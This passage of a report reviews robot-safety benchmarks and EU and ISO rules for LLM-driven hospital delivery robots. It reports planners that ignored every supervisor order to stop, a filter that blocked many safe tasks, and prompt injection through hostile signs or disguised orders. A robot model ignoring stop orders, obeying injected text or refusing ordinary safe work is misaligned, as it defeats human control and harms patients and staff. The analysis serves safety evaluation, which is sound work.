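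### When a poor planner looks careful

A robot can also fail to carry out a harmful order because it lacks the skill. SafeAgentBench has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones, and the safe tasks help distinguish lack of skill from caution. Suppose a planner completes 80% of the safe tasks it accepts but only 60% of the hazardous tasks it accepts. If the two sets are equally difficult, the 20-point gap suggests that the planner deliberately fails some hazardous tasks.

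Using this method, Yin and colleagues found that poor planning prevented more harm than refusals and deliberate failures combined in all nine systems. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. CoELA refused none, but caused the hazard in only 16% of cases because it rarely completed anything. A hospital that improved such a system's planning could make it more dangerous, even if the system still refused harmful orders as often as before.

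The team also placed a GPT-4 filter between the planner and the robot to check each step. The filter stopped some hazardous tasks but also blocked many safe ones, and it hardly helped with longer tasks that needed a precaution along the way, such as turning off a stove.

The refusal rates are now mainly of historical interest. LLM-Planner, one of the nine systems, refused none of the detailed hazardous tasks with GPT-4, but *SafeMind* (2025) reports a refusal rate of 37% for it with GPT-4o. The later test may have differed in other ways, but a maker should not quote an old model's refusal rate for a robot that runs a newer model.

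### Finishing the task after someone says stop

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, tested permissions and human control directly. They ran four planning systems through 125 simulated household scenarios. For example, a cabinet was off limits without a supervisor's approval, or a supervisor intervened halfway through a task. One system had a filter that checked permissions and obeyed interventions. That system made no unauthorised calls and complied with every intervention, but it completed only 69.6% of its tasks, while the others completed 88.0% to 89.6%.

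Part of that apparent loss of about 20 percentage points comes from the scoring. In the 25 intervention scenarios, two of the unfiltered systems ignored the supervisor every time and completed all their tasks, which the benchmark counted as successes. The filtered system obeyed and completed 52%. Without those scenarios, the filtered system completed 74% of its tasks and each of the others 87%, a difference of 13 points. A hospital should count a delivery as a failure if the robot completes it after a valid order to stop.

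The filter's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. The benchmark's designers wrote the permissions table that determined the right answers, and the filter was built to enforce the same kind of permissions, so the trials mainly show that it worked as designed.

All four systems scored at least 99.7% on recovery, but each completed less than half of its tasks in the scenarios with faults. The score measures whether a robot contains a problem and calls for help at the right time, and even a system that blindly retried rarely broke a rule. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios were too easy. A more useful measure for a delivery robot would be the time from a refused action to the package's arrival.

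None of the three benchmarks covers the notice in the corridor.

| Benchmark | Source of the trouble | What it scores | What a hospital would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | A user who gives a hazardous order | Simulated outcomes and written plans | Orders from people with no right to give them |
| RoboJailBench | A user's order, reworded or disguised | "Okay" or "deny" for a still picture | Movement, and hostile text in the surroundings |
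| EmbodiedGovBench | Restricted actions, faults, software updates and interventions | Logs of simulated actions | False supervisors, signs and voices |

### What European law and the ISO standard require

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers robots as machines and, after a correction to the original date, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Machines must record evidence of interventions in that software, and their control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation.

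The rule on corruption fits an altered system prompt well if the robot's safety depends on that prompt, but not the notice about Station 101, which leaves the software and stored data intact. The rule on malicious attempts would probably apply if a sign made the robot drive into a patient. It is less clear whether that rule would apply to a collision-free trip to Station 103, because the regulation is mainly about hazards that the machine itself creates.

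A more relevant rule bars machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. A diverted delivery arguably breaks that limit, but it is uncertain whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its language model stays the same after it is sold.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Under the adopted text, makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet the main requirements from 11 December 2027. The EU can amend these dates and the one for machinery, so makers should check the current versions of both laws.

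The act requires secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and protection of data, commands and programs against changes the user has not authorised. A maker would find it hard to justify selling a networked robot with ROS 2's security features switched off. A planner that obeys a hostile sign has a weakness that an outsider can exploit, even though the sign doesn't change a stored command or break into an account. The maker would therefore probably have to consider prompt injection in the risk assessment the act requires. The act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or describe how to test for one.

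ISO 10218:2025 is an international safety standard in two parts, one for industrial robots and one for the workplaces where companies install them. This edition added cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. The standard covers a robot arm in a factory but not a hospital delivery robot, which is a service robot. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, although makers can use EU-recognised ones to help show that they comply with the law.

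None of these texts sets a test for how a robot handles a well-formed order from someone with no right to give it. A hospital can write such a test into its purchase contract, specifying the attack conditions, the matching orders from authorized people and the number of trials, and require the maker to repeat the test whenever the model changes.
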